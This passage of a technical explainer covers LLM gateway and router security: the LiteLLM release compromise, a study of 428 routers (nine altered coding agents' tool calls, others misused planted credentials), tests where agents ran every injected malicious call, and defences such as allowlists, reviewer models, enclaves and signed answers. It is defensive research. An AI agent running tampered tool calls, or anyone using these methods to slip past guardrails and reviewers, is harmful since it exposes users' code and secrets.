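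Releases normally needed a further approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway.

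LiteLLM's release process published the malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it removed from PyPI by 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the container registry. Labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to these images, so a company using one of them could receive the malware without choosing a new version.

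| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold | A compromised scanner in the build process | A master key that LiteLLM had leaked in May |
| How the malware reached PyPI | The attackers uploaded it directly | LiteLLM's own release process published it |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 (PyPI) | About 49,000 (Wiz) |

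The figure from Wiz, a cloud security company, appears in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Wiz also found that someone was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours of the release.

The October malware was particularly damaging on a gateway. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), it took provider keys from LiteLLM's database, as well as passwords and cloud credentials from the rest of the machine. It also installed a backdoor and ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Users therefore had to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, and replace every secret the machine could reach.

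LiteLLM corrected its explanation as the investigation continued. It first suspected that the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) had already reported that the attacker used stolen tokens to submit and approve the release. LiteLLM kept its early updates online, marked them as partly inaccurate, and named Wang's account as authoritative.

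### Why the March hardening did not help

On 30 October LiteLLM published a further post about why its March improvements had not prevented the attack and what it was changing. The sequence of events already explains much of the failure:

| Improvement after March | What it protects against | Why it did not stop the October release |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated build steps | A compromised tool reading release credentials | The attacker controlled the GitHub accounts that configure the steps |
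| Separate release repository | An intruder in the main repository reaching the release process | The owner's token covered both repositories |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a long-lived PyPI token | The attacker used the trusted process itself |
| Signed container images | Images that someone else made | LiteLLM's process signed the malicious images |
| Release labels that nobody can reassign | Someone replacing an existing version | The malware had a new version number |

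Each improvement addressed a way to bypass LiteLLM's release process, but in October the attacker used that process, through accounts with permission to change it.

In its first report, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were not very independent, because the organisation's owner could override both the restrictions on the release repository and the approval rule. A control outside GitHub might have stopped the attacker, such as a second approval at PyPI or a signing device that requires a person to be present. LiteLLM's office device was a partial version of this, but LiteLLM enforced the device's approval through GitHub, where an owner could remove the requirement.

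The company also focused its improvements on the gateway and its releases, while an experimental product held the company's most powerful token. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have prevented this attack. Giving the Agent Platform an account with access to only a few repositories would have limited the damage even if the key was still valid.

### What a signed release proves

The malicious October images had genuine signatures. Like the attestations on the TanStack packages, these correctly identified the process that made the files, but they didn't show that the source code was legitimate or that the people whose accounts approved the release had approved it themselves.

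| Question | March packages | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Did LiteLLM's release process make it? | No | Yes |
| Did it match LiteLLM's official source code? | No | Almost certainly not, since the process fetched the attacker's code |
| Did anyone at LiteLLM approve it? | No | No, although two engineers' accounts did |

Comparing the released file with the official source would probably have exposed both attacks. LiteLLM made this comparison by hand after March, and an independent party could do it automatically for every release before users install it. The comparison would have missed the keyv attack, where only a review of the code itself could have helped, because the attacker had put the malicious code in the official repository.

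The October attack also made LiteLLM's signing key suspect, so the company replaced it on 23 October. Since March, the company had advised users to check images against the copy of the key in one unchangeable version of its source code. Anyone who kept doing this would presumably have accepted a saved copy of the malicious image and rejected new, clean ones.

Users also had to decide whether to trust the replacement key, which came from a GitHub organisation that an attacker had controlled two days earlier. By 30 October, LiteLLM had added the new key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key, to its incident report, and GitHub displayed the change of key as verified.

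On 15 November LiteLLM announced that it had moved to keyless signing, which uses a key that exists only briefly. The release process proves its identity to an outside service, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the image. Users then check that the signature was produced by a named process. The check given in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* for 4 December specifies a particular workflow in LiteLLM's release repository.

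Keyless signing removes the stored key that a thief could copy and use to sign malware elsewhere. But the October attacker ran the malicious release from the official repository, so a keyless signature would probably have been valid too. How much protection such a signature provides depends on who can change the workflow it identifies.

On 12 November, LiteLLM also began releasing fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before making them public. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now turn this information into an attack before users have upgraded. Organisations with access to the registry benefit, but everyone else remains exposed for longer to a flaw that LiteLLM has already fixed. The registry is also another distribution channel that LiteLLM has to protect, although the October attack did not affect its separate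 release for enterprise customers.

### The control plane

A gateway's control plane is the settings and administrative functions that determine its behavior. LiteLLM uses a single control plane for models, agents and tools. Depending on their permissions, administrators can choose which provider receives a request, which tools an agent may use and which guardrails apply.

Someone with administrator access can therefore alter an agent's traffic without publishing a malicious release. They could turn off a guardrail for one team or send that team's requests to a different model. The gateway would be working correctly, and the change would look like routine administration.

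This kind of access is sometimes easy to get. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan by Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The scan left out gateways inside private networks, so the share among all installations may be quite different. LiteLLM has also fixed a flaw that could have let someone without credentials reach management functions in some deployments.

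LiteLLM lets teams select guardrails in a web interface, without editing a configuration file or restarting the gateway. When settings are in a file, a company can keep a history of the file and require a second person to approve each change, but a change in the web interface leaves only whatever record the gateway makes.

The control plane therefore needs alerts and records separate from the logs of model traffic. The record of each change should include the old and new settings, the time and the account responsible. The gateway should immediately send each record to a system that the gateway's administrators cannot edit, because an intruder with their access could otherwise erase it. Disabling a guardrail, adding an administrator or changing where requests go should alert someone immediately.

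The record will name an account but may not identify the person using it. According to Wang, the attacker in October spread the work across several stolen identities to avoid attracting attention in LiteLLM's audit logs. A company could require a second person to approve the most sensitive changes on a separate system, so that control of the gateway would not be enough to make them.

A company can also test its guardrails from outside by regularly sending a harmless request that one of them must block. If the request gets through, the guardrail has failed or someone has changed it, even if the administrator's page still lists it as active.

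## A study of 428 third-party model routers

A company that runs its own LiteLLM gateway can choose its administrators and read its logs. Customers of a third-party router can't, because someone else runs the server. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of what router operators do with this control. Nine of the 428 routers they tested altered the commands that a coding agent was about to run.

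### Why people use routers

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in the user's region as benefits of third-party routers. Like LiteLLM, these routers also offer many models through one account and can switch providers when one is down.

Access matters most in countries that the model providers don't serve. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially offer Claude or GPT models to users in mainland China. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that more developers there are turning to routers, often called relays. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other US models. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭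 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column about the same trade, puts the price at about 10% of the official rate.

The source of the accounts may partly explain such discounts. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, describes research by the security company Team Cymru. The most common relay software can let programs use ordinary subscriptions, and relays share pooled accounts among several customers. Team Cymru says account sellers obtain credentials by exploiting promotional offers and possibly by theft.

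In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays stored users' data without adequate encryption, so the data could leak or be sold. The ministry also said that the market included legitimate operators.

### Why a router reads everything in plain text

Encryption on the web protects data between the two ends of a connection. When developers enter a router's address in their agent's settings, the router becomes one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what then happens to a request:

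1. The agent sends the request to the router over an encrypted connection, with a key that the router issued.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the key and picks one of its own accounts with a model provider.
3. It attaches that account's credential and sends the request to the provider over a second encrypted connection.
4. The provider's answer arrives over the second connection. The router decrypts it, records the token usage for billing and sends the answer to the agent over the first.

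The router can read the full conversation even when both of its connections are secure. It needs some of this access, for example to find out which model the customer wants, but it also receives any password in the files that the agent reads.

A request may pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a developer who buys access from a reseller, which gets it from an aggregator, which uses the large router OpenRouter. All three can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that one compromised router can alter a tool call without the others detecting it.

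### How Liu and colleagues tested the routers

The researchers bought access to 28 routers from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from Shopify stores. They collected 400 free routers from public communities. They opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The agent ran commands, installed packages and edited files to complete its tasks, some of which came from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal work.

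The sandbox ran every returned tool call and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. Liu and colleagues counted a router as malicious only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled, so harmless formatting changes did not count.

The researchers also planted bait in the traffic, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service, which they monitored for later use, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

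| What the router did | Paid, of 28 | Free, of 400 | All, of 428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) | 9 (2.1%) |
| Altered them only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) | 17 (4.0%) |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |

The higher rate for paid routers comes from a single malicious router. One more would have doubled the rate to 7.1%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paying makes a malicious router more or less likely. Free routers make up 93% of the sample, so the overall rate is close to theirs.

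More routers misused credentials than tampered with commands. Copying a credential doesn't change the answer, so the customer sees no sign of the theft. The researchers could detect it only when someone used the bait credentials, so a router that stored them for later would have passed the test.

The operator of a tested router may not have made an alteration, since a supplier further along the chain could have made it. A customer who switches to another reseller may still end up with the same supplier.

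### Why 2.1% is not a market-wide rate

Most of the routers Liu and colleagues studied came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample was not drawn at random from the whole market. The free routers mostly ran one of two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api. The study excluded enterprise services and routers that require an invitation. It discusses OpenRouter and LiteLLM but did not test them, so the 2.1% figure does not cover either.

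The market is also far larger than the sample. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, 87% of them running sub2api, and its count later passed 80,000. These are counts of servers, and one seller can run several, so they don't directly give the number of routers. A random sample of 428 could still have produced a reasonable estimate, but nobody knows how the tested routers differ from the rest or how much of the market's traffic each one carries.

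If the confirmed cases are correct, nine is a minimum for the sample. A router that altered one answer in 200 at random would have a 61% chance of getting through a test of 100 answers without altering any. A router that alters answers only in particular circumstances is even harder to catch, because a test must create those circumstances to reveal it. Liu and colleagues conclude that no test of fixed length can prove that a router never alters answers.

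### A later test of 20 routers

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported tests of 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose services that had English-language websites and accepted cards or PayPal. They sent harmless requests for code and installation help, and none of the 3,332 answers they screened contained a confirmed malicious addition.

This result is compatible with the earlier study. If 2.1% of such routers altered tool calls, about 65% of samples of 20 would still include none that did. Wu and colleagues also sent separate requests without secrets and never ran a returned command, so their tests would not have triggered a router that attacks only working agents. They warn against pooling the two sets of results.

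Four routers also returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, which the official services never did. All 30 calls were for a harmless placeholder tool, and 24 came from one router. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. A fault in translating between formats could explain the calls. Even so, an agent's own software should reject any tool call that the request did not permit.

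Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three routers reported about 4,400. The routers may have added their own instructions to the request or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and customers were charged for the extra tokens there. Any added instructions would also change what the model reads, and they would not appear in a log kept on the customer's machine.

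In the first round, accuracy differed from the official model's for seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price, and for two of the ten that charged the same or more. Some routers may have been substituting a cheaper model, although added instructions can also reduce accuracy. With so few routers, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Honest routers with weak security

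A router can expose its customers even if its operator never touches their traffic. Liu and colleagues studied this with two decoys.

For the first, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, including in more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone unrelated had used the key. But an honest reseller could buy access that depends on a stolen key like this one without knowing where its customers' requests end up.

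The second decoy consisted of relay servers with known weaknesses or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. They received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. People then started sending real agent traffic through them:

| Traffic through the weak relays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens billed | About 2 billion |
| Text of requests and answers | About 13 GB |
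| Codex sessions | 440, across 398 projects or machines |
| Credentials exposed | 99 |
| Sessions that ran tool calls without asking the user | 401 |

The sessions belonged to strangers who presumably didn't know their requests were passing through a research decoy. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers. An attacker controlling the same servers could have read everything and sent commands to all 440 sessions, 91% of which did not require a person to approve commands.

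Well-maintained software can have similar weaknesses. In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that let anyone with a valid login make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. Versions 1.97.0 and later don't have this flaw. A company that ran an affected version should replace its keys if it doesn't fully trust everyone who had a login.

### Three defences on the user's side

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that users can install without help from the router or the provider. They generated the test data with their own scripts, so their results may not hold for real attacks.

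| Defence | Simple alterations | Subtler alterations | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed policy gate | Blocked 100% | Blocked 100% of one type; no test of the other | 1.0% | Keeping lists of approved sites and packages |
| Anomaly screening | Flagged 89.0% | Flagged about 50% | 6.7% | Reviewing the flagged calls |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | None | About 1.26 KB of storage per entry |

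The policy gate stops a shell command if it downloads from a site or installs a package that the user has not approved. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in the test and wrongly blocked about ten of 1,000 harmless ones, all of them downloads from alternative sites missing from the approved list. In a further test, the attacker knew about the gate and every sample got past it. Liu and colleagues still consider it the strongest defence available, but only as a filter for obvious attacks.

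A Claude Code hook can act as such a gate, but if the hook crashes or times out, an agent set to approve everything will run the call anyway. The developer therefore has to write the hook to refuse any command it can't interpret, and check that the hook runs.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and a router alters one, the screening would flag about 67 harmless calls and have an 89% chance of flagging the altered one. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% reduced detection of simple alterations to 43.5%. The screening is probably most useful for deciding which calls a person should review first.

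Software can add entries to an append-only log but can't change old ones. After an incident, users can check the log to see which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials those sessions exposed, though the log doesn't prevent attacks. A million entries would take up only 1.26 GB. The log should leave out passwords and keys, and users should store it where the router can't reach it.

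None of the three defences can confirm that the model wrote a given tool call, which would take a signature from the provider or hardware attestation of the router. They also don't prevent credential theft, because the router receives the secret before any of them examines the answer. Users can limit the damage by giving agents credentials with narrow permissions and replacing any that have passed through a router they no longer trust.

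### What coding agents do with altered answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, would accept altered tool calls. None of the programs checked whether the model's response had been changed. The test measured only whether the calls arrived in a usable form, and a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped them.

In July, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* and measured whether agents ran the altered calls. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. They recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed the recorded answers to the agent with one altered, so that any difference came from the alteration and not from chance variation in the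 model.

Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 of each of four kinds: running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and compromising the packages that a project uses. They tried each call on all three tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and subtlety level. With four agents and four levels, there were 19,200 runs in total. The agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

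All four agents were running in their most permissive modes, so there was little to stop the calls, but six stricter configurations also blocked none of them. According to Fu and colleagues, Claude Code's planning mode tells the model not to change anything, but this instruction doesn't constrain a router that alters the model's answer afterwards. Some of the other modes send proposed actions to a model for review, but those requests went through the same router.

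Fu and colleagues left out the mode in which Claude Code repeatedly asks a person for approval, so their results don't show how well human approval works. They used only three tasks and ran each combination once. The router in their tests was always hostile, so the 0% measures how vulnerable an agent is behind a hostile router, not how common such routers are.

An attack would also be hard to notice from the agent's work. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably see nothing wrong. With Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by about 0.9 percentage points for two of the underlying models and 7.3 points for the other two, and the agent took between 0.3 and 2.1 extra steps on average.

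### Why the same kind of gate did worse

Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. The first was an allowlist of approved sites and packages, similar to Liu's gate. In the second, a separate model reviewed each proposed action. They tried four models as the reviewer.

| Defence | Malicious calls stopped | Share of all blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
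| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The ranges cover the four levels of subtlety. The allowlist stopped less than half of the malicious calls, whereas Liu's gate stopped all of those in the earlier test. This is probably because Liu and colleagues tested the gate on unapproved downloads and packages, which are exactly what it checks for. In the later study, 123 of the 400 malicious calls wrote or edited files directly, and many of these would have involved no download or installation. The 100% therefore fairly measures how well a gate enforces its own list, but it is a poor guide to how much the gate protects a coding agent.

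The false-alarm figures measure different things. Liu's 1.0% is the share of harmless commands that the gate blocked. Fu's 30–44% is the share of blocked calls that turned out to be harmless, which can be high even if the defence blocks few calls. At the simplest level of alteration, for example, the allowlist blocked 419 malicious calls and 231 harmless ones.

In these tests, Claude Code never sent edits of existing files to the reviewer model. Such edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped at most 88% of the calls.

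The reviewers reached their models through the providers' official services, so the hostile router couldn't interfere with them. Many router customers can't do this, because they use a router to reach models they can't access directly. They could instead use a reviewer from a provider that serves them, or run a smaller model on their own machine.

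## Proving that a router passed on the model's answer unchanged

Users need help from the router's operator or the model provider to confirm that the model wrote a tool call. The operator can run the router inside hardware that stops even the operator from reading or changing the traffic, or the provider can sign each answer so that the client can check it. Router operators can adopt the hardware on their own. Signatures require the providers' cooperation, but they work even if every router on the way is malicious.

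### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware stops everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program and data inside. A router's customers connect remotely, however, and need to know which program the enclave is running.

Remote attestation lets the client check which program the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program it has loaded. On request, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, and the client can trace the signature back to the hardware's maker. Changing one line of the program would change the measurement.

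A measurement means little until someone matches it to source code. AEGIS, the router design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, requires the operator to publish the code and build instructions. The customer or their coding agent reads the code, builds it and confirms that the result has the same measurement. The operator also signs each release and records it in a public append-only log. As long as outsiders monitor the log, the operator can't secretly give one customer a different version.

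### One request through AEGIS

The customer installs a small program, called a sidecar, between the agent and the router. The first three steps below happen once per session, and the rest happen for every request.

1. The sidecar connects to the enclave and sends it a random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate that secures this connection.
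3. The sidecar checks that the hardware's signature is genuine, that debugging is off and that the measurement is the one the customer approved. The random number shows that the report is new, and the certificate hash ties it to this connection. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing.
4. The sidecar sends the request. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the operator's software outside handles only encrypted data.
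5. The enclave passes the customer's router key and a few labels, such as the model's name, to the operator's software. That software replies with the name of a provider and the credential for one of the operator's accounts.
6. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list inside the measured program and forwards the request unchanged over a second encrypted connection.
7. The enclave returns the answer unchanged, piece by piece, and reports the token counts to the operator for billing.

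The order matters because a customer who checks the enclave only after receiving an answer has already revealed the request. Without the fixed list of addresses, the operator could have the enclave send the readable text to any server the operator chose.

The provider keys stay outside the enclave, in the operator's own storage. Malware in the operator's ordinary software could therefore steal those keys, as the October release of LiteLLM did, but it couldn't read the customers' conversations.

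Keeping accounts and billing outside also makes the trusted program small, at 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway, which selects providers and handles payments inside its enclave.

### The tests and the delay

The researchers assumed that an attacker controls everything on the router's machine outside the enclave, and that the hardware, the provider and the model are sound. They tried four attacks from the earlier study by Liu and colleagues: altering a tool call, substituting a malicious package with a similar name, altering calls only under chosen conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The tests confirm that, under those assumptions, the design removes the operator's access to the text, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware.

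The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with one processor core and 3 GiB of memory reserved for the enclave.

| What the researchers measured | Median added delay |
|---|---|
| Small request, same relay program without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| Request of 1 MB | 52 ms |
| Request of 4 MB, such as one with large images | 183 ms |
| Opening an attested session | 12 ms, once |
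| Time until the first token of a streamed answer | 19.5 ms |

All 300 requests in a test with three real services succeeded. Median response times were between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, so most users wouldn't notice the difference. One of the services was OpenRouter, which is itself a router, so the guarantee for requests sent there ended at OpenRouter's servers. AEGIS could in principle require the next router to run in an enclave as well, but the prototype doesn't do this.

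### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. To test whether customers could realistically review AEGIS, the researchers planted ten flaws in a minimal version of its code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two flaws Codex missed would have let the operator control which model the request named. The test was easy because the program was small, and a malicious author would presumably hide a flaw more carefully.

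The measurement also doesn't cover settings that the enclave loads afterwards. AEGIS mostly avoids this problem by fixing the provider addresses in the measured program, but the operator then has to release a new version for customers to approve whenever it adds an address. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) argues that a useful gateway can't fix every routing choice in this way. In its design, the client sends a contract that limits the permitted routes, fallbacks and prices, and the enclave applies the operator's policy only within those limits. The operator can then change settings without a new measurement, but the client has to write a sensible contract.

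Attackers can also break the hardware's protections. In 2018, researchers extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves with an attack called Foreshadow, and a 2024 attack called CacheWarp worked against a different type of protected machine. Neither targeted Nitro, but customers of a router like the prototype still have to trust Amazon's hardware and the key that signs its reports.

Encryption also doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces in a streamed answer. A router operator could do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, because all the traffic passes through the operator's machine and the operator can generate training examples from its own accounts. The enclave could pad every piece to the same size, and the operator couldn't switch the padding off, but AEGIS doesn't yet do this.

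Finally, the provider could run a cheaper model than the one it charges for, and AEGIS would still deliver that model's answer unchanged. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews ways to check for this. One method, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that the provider ran the right model, but it only handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and can take several minutes per proof. Customers can use only one of the reviewed methods without the provider's help, which is to compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Companies with closed models don't release such a copy, so their customers can detect only whether the service has changed over time.

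### What a provider's signature has to cover

A signature on the answer alone would not stop a dishonest router from returning a genuine answer to a different question, or one from a cheaper model. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a certificate that covers the request, the answer, the model's name and a request number that the client has never used before.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete last year's logs. The model returns a tool call that deletes the folder "logs-2025", and a router changes the folder name to "logs-2026". The provider has already computed short fingerprints (hashes) of the request and the answer, combined them with the model's name and the request number, and signed the result. The client now computes these values itself from what it sent and received. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

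| Part of the certificate | Value the provider signed | Value the client computes | What a router could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request number | 71 | 71 | Return an old answer again |
| Model | Model A | Model A | Present a cheaper model's answer as Model A's |
| Request | 52b8 | 52b8 | Send the model a different request |
| Answer | c40e ("delete logs-2025") | 19fa ("delete logs-2026") | Change the tool call |

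The last row doesn't match, so the client rejects the answer before the harness deletes anything. The router can also compute the new fingerprint, but can't sign it without the provider's secret key.

In tests by Yao and colleagues, signing took the provider an average of 3.8 milliseconds, and checking took the client 2.5 milliseconds. Each certificate was about 150 bytes long. This overhead is unlikely to be the reason providers don't sign.

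A router could still delete the signature, which would work if the client accepts unsigned answers. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by telling the client in advance which routes must have signatures. The client gets this rule and the provider's public key directly from the provider's website. For users who can't reach the provider, the client software can also include both. The router can then avoid the check only by not forwarding answers, which the user will notice.

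### Streamed and reformatted answers

Signing each piece of a streamed answer separately would not reveal that a router had dropped or reordered some of them, and a single signature on the whole answer arrives only at the end. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, links the pieces in a chain. The chain starts from a hash of the request, *c*₀, and each new piece updates it:

*c*ᵢ = hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, hash(*i*, piece *i*))

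The provider signs the final value. If the model sends three pieces and a router drops the second, the client's chain has two links and ends in a different value. Swapping two pieces also changes the final value, because each piece's number is part of its hash.

An agent that acts on an early piece of the answer would still act before the final check. Guan's design lets the provider add signatures partway through, so a harness could hold back each tool call until a signature covers it. AEGIS doesn't have this problem, because its encrypted connections protect every piece as it arrives.

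Routers make harmless formatting changes, such as reordering fields, changing spacing and regrouping the pieces of a stream, and any of these would break a signature on the exact bytes. Guan converts each message to a standard form before hashing it, so spacing and field order don't affect the hash, but regrouping the pieces still breaks the chain.

Luo and colleagues instead sign only the parts of the response that determine the agent's actions: the tool calls, in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. In their test, the signing program ran in front of the models, where a provider would run it, and a real open-source router sat between it and the client. The client rejected every altered tool call and accepted all unaltered answers, and the added delay was 0.0167%.

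This leaves the model's ordinary text unsigned. A router could change a file summary or the explanation that a user reads before approving a command. An optional layer of encryption would prevent this by hiding the message from the router, except for the fields it needs for forwarding, such as the model's name. But a company's gateway could then no longer inspect the text for personal data or injected instructions.

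### Whether providers sign their answers

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that providers attached nothing to their answers that a client could use to verify them. In October, Yao and colleagues were still proposing signatures for this purpose, which providers would have to adopt. So probably no major provider signs whole answers yet. Guan tested the design only on a simulated provider on one computer, where checking took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

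Providers do protect some of what they send. OpenAI can return a model's reasoning as an encrypted item, which the client sends back with the next request. An incident report from LiteLLM shows that OpenAI checks these items. In February 2026, companies were using the LiteLLM gateway to spread requests across several OpenAI accounts. First requests worked normally, but when a follow-up request went to a different organisation's account from the one that had created the item, OpenAI rejected it because it couldn't verify the encrypted content.

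This check protects the provider's own material when it comes back. The client can't use it to detect whether a router changed the tool call that accompanied the reasoning. The incident involved no attacker. The gateway was balancing traffic between accounts, which is one of the reasons companies use it. The integrity check didn't allow for this, so it stopped legitimate work.

### Choosing between the two

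| | Router in an enclave | Answers signed by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | The router's operator and the customer | The provider and the customer |
| Altered tool calls | The operator can't make them | The client detects them |
| Secrets in the request | Hidden from the operator | Visible to the router unless the client also encrypts them |
| Several routers in a row | Each one needs an enclave | One signature covers the whole route |
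| What the customer has to trust | The measured code and the hardware | The provider and the customer's copy of its public key |
| Evidence after the session | None in the AEGIS prototype | A signature that the customer can store with the answer |

The row on several routers is probably the most important for customers who buy from resellers, because an enclave at the reseller wouldn't protect them from a dishonest supplier further along the route. A provider's signature would expose a change made anywhere on the route, but it wouldn't stop credential theft, so customers who send secrets through a router would also need encryption or an enclave.

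An enclave could also sign the answers it relays, which would give customers a lasting record without the provider's help. The signature would prove what the enclave received and passed on, but if the enclave got the answer from another router, the signature wouldn't prove that the model wrote it.

### Signatures for authorised changes

AEGIS relays everything unchanged, so it can't translate between providers' formats, redact personal data or apply a guardrail that edits answers. An operator could move these functions into the enclave, but customers would then have a larger measured program to review. Provider signatures also make it harder for a router to offer format conversion, stored answers and agreed fallback models, which Wu and colleagues list as normal parts of its service. Conversion changes the bytes that the provider signed. A stored answer contains an earlier request's number,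 so the client would reject it as a replay. A fallback causes less trouble because the signature names the model that answered, so the client can check whether the user allowed that model.

Suppose the phone-number redactor from the earlier example runs on a company's gateway. The provider signs the model's tool call to text PHONE-1. The gateway then restores the real number, so the client's signature check fails, just as it would if an attacker had substituted another number. If the company turns off the check to keep the redactor working, it also loses its protection against the attacker.

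Guan proposes that the gateway sign its own changes. The client then receives a series of signed receipts:

1. The provider's receipt contains the hash of the original answer.
2. The gateway's receipt contains that hash, the hash of the changed answer and the name of the rule that the gateway applied.
3. The final signature covers the answer that the client receives.

The client checks that each receipt starts from the hash where the previous one ended, and that it trusts every signer. A router without a trusted key can't add a valid receipt, so its changes still cause the check to fail. Similar receipts can cover changes to the request. If the gateway edits a streamed answer, the client can't verify any of it until the stream ends, so the harness has to hold back all tool calls until then.

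A receipt identifies who made a change but doesn't show that the change followed the rule. An attacker who took over the gateway could send texts to a different number and sign a receipt that describes this as restoring personal data. Under Yao and colleagues' stricter design, a router may change a request only by adding text from a list that an independent auditor has approved, and it has to prove this to the client without revealing the list. Generating the proof took 4.2 seconds on average, though most of that overlapped with the model's own work. The design doesn't allow any changes to answers.

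The phone number allows a simpler solution. Because the user typed it, the gateway can send the client the signed original along with the changed version. The client verifies the provider's signature on the original, then checks that the changed version differs only in having the user's number in place of PHONE-1. This doesn't work for a guardrail that removes something the user isn't allowed to read, such as another customer's address. The client can't have that original, so it has to rely on the gateway's receipt.

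## Test harnesses and the trustworthiness of their results

A test harness gives a model a series of tasks, handles its tool calls and scores the results. A signature or an enclave can show that the model's answer arrived unchanged, but the score also depends on how the harness set the task and graded the answer. Governments and companies use these scores to judge how capable or dangerous a model is, so a faulty harness can mislead people who never use the model.

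### What hooks do in a test

An agent being tested on customer refunds should not issue real ones. A developer can intercept the tool call at a hook and return a simulated result instead. LangChain's ready-made middleware includes a tool emulator, which uses a language model to generate the result. This saves developers from building a test version of every tool, but the generated result may differ from the real tool's, and the agent's later steps depend on it.

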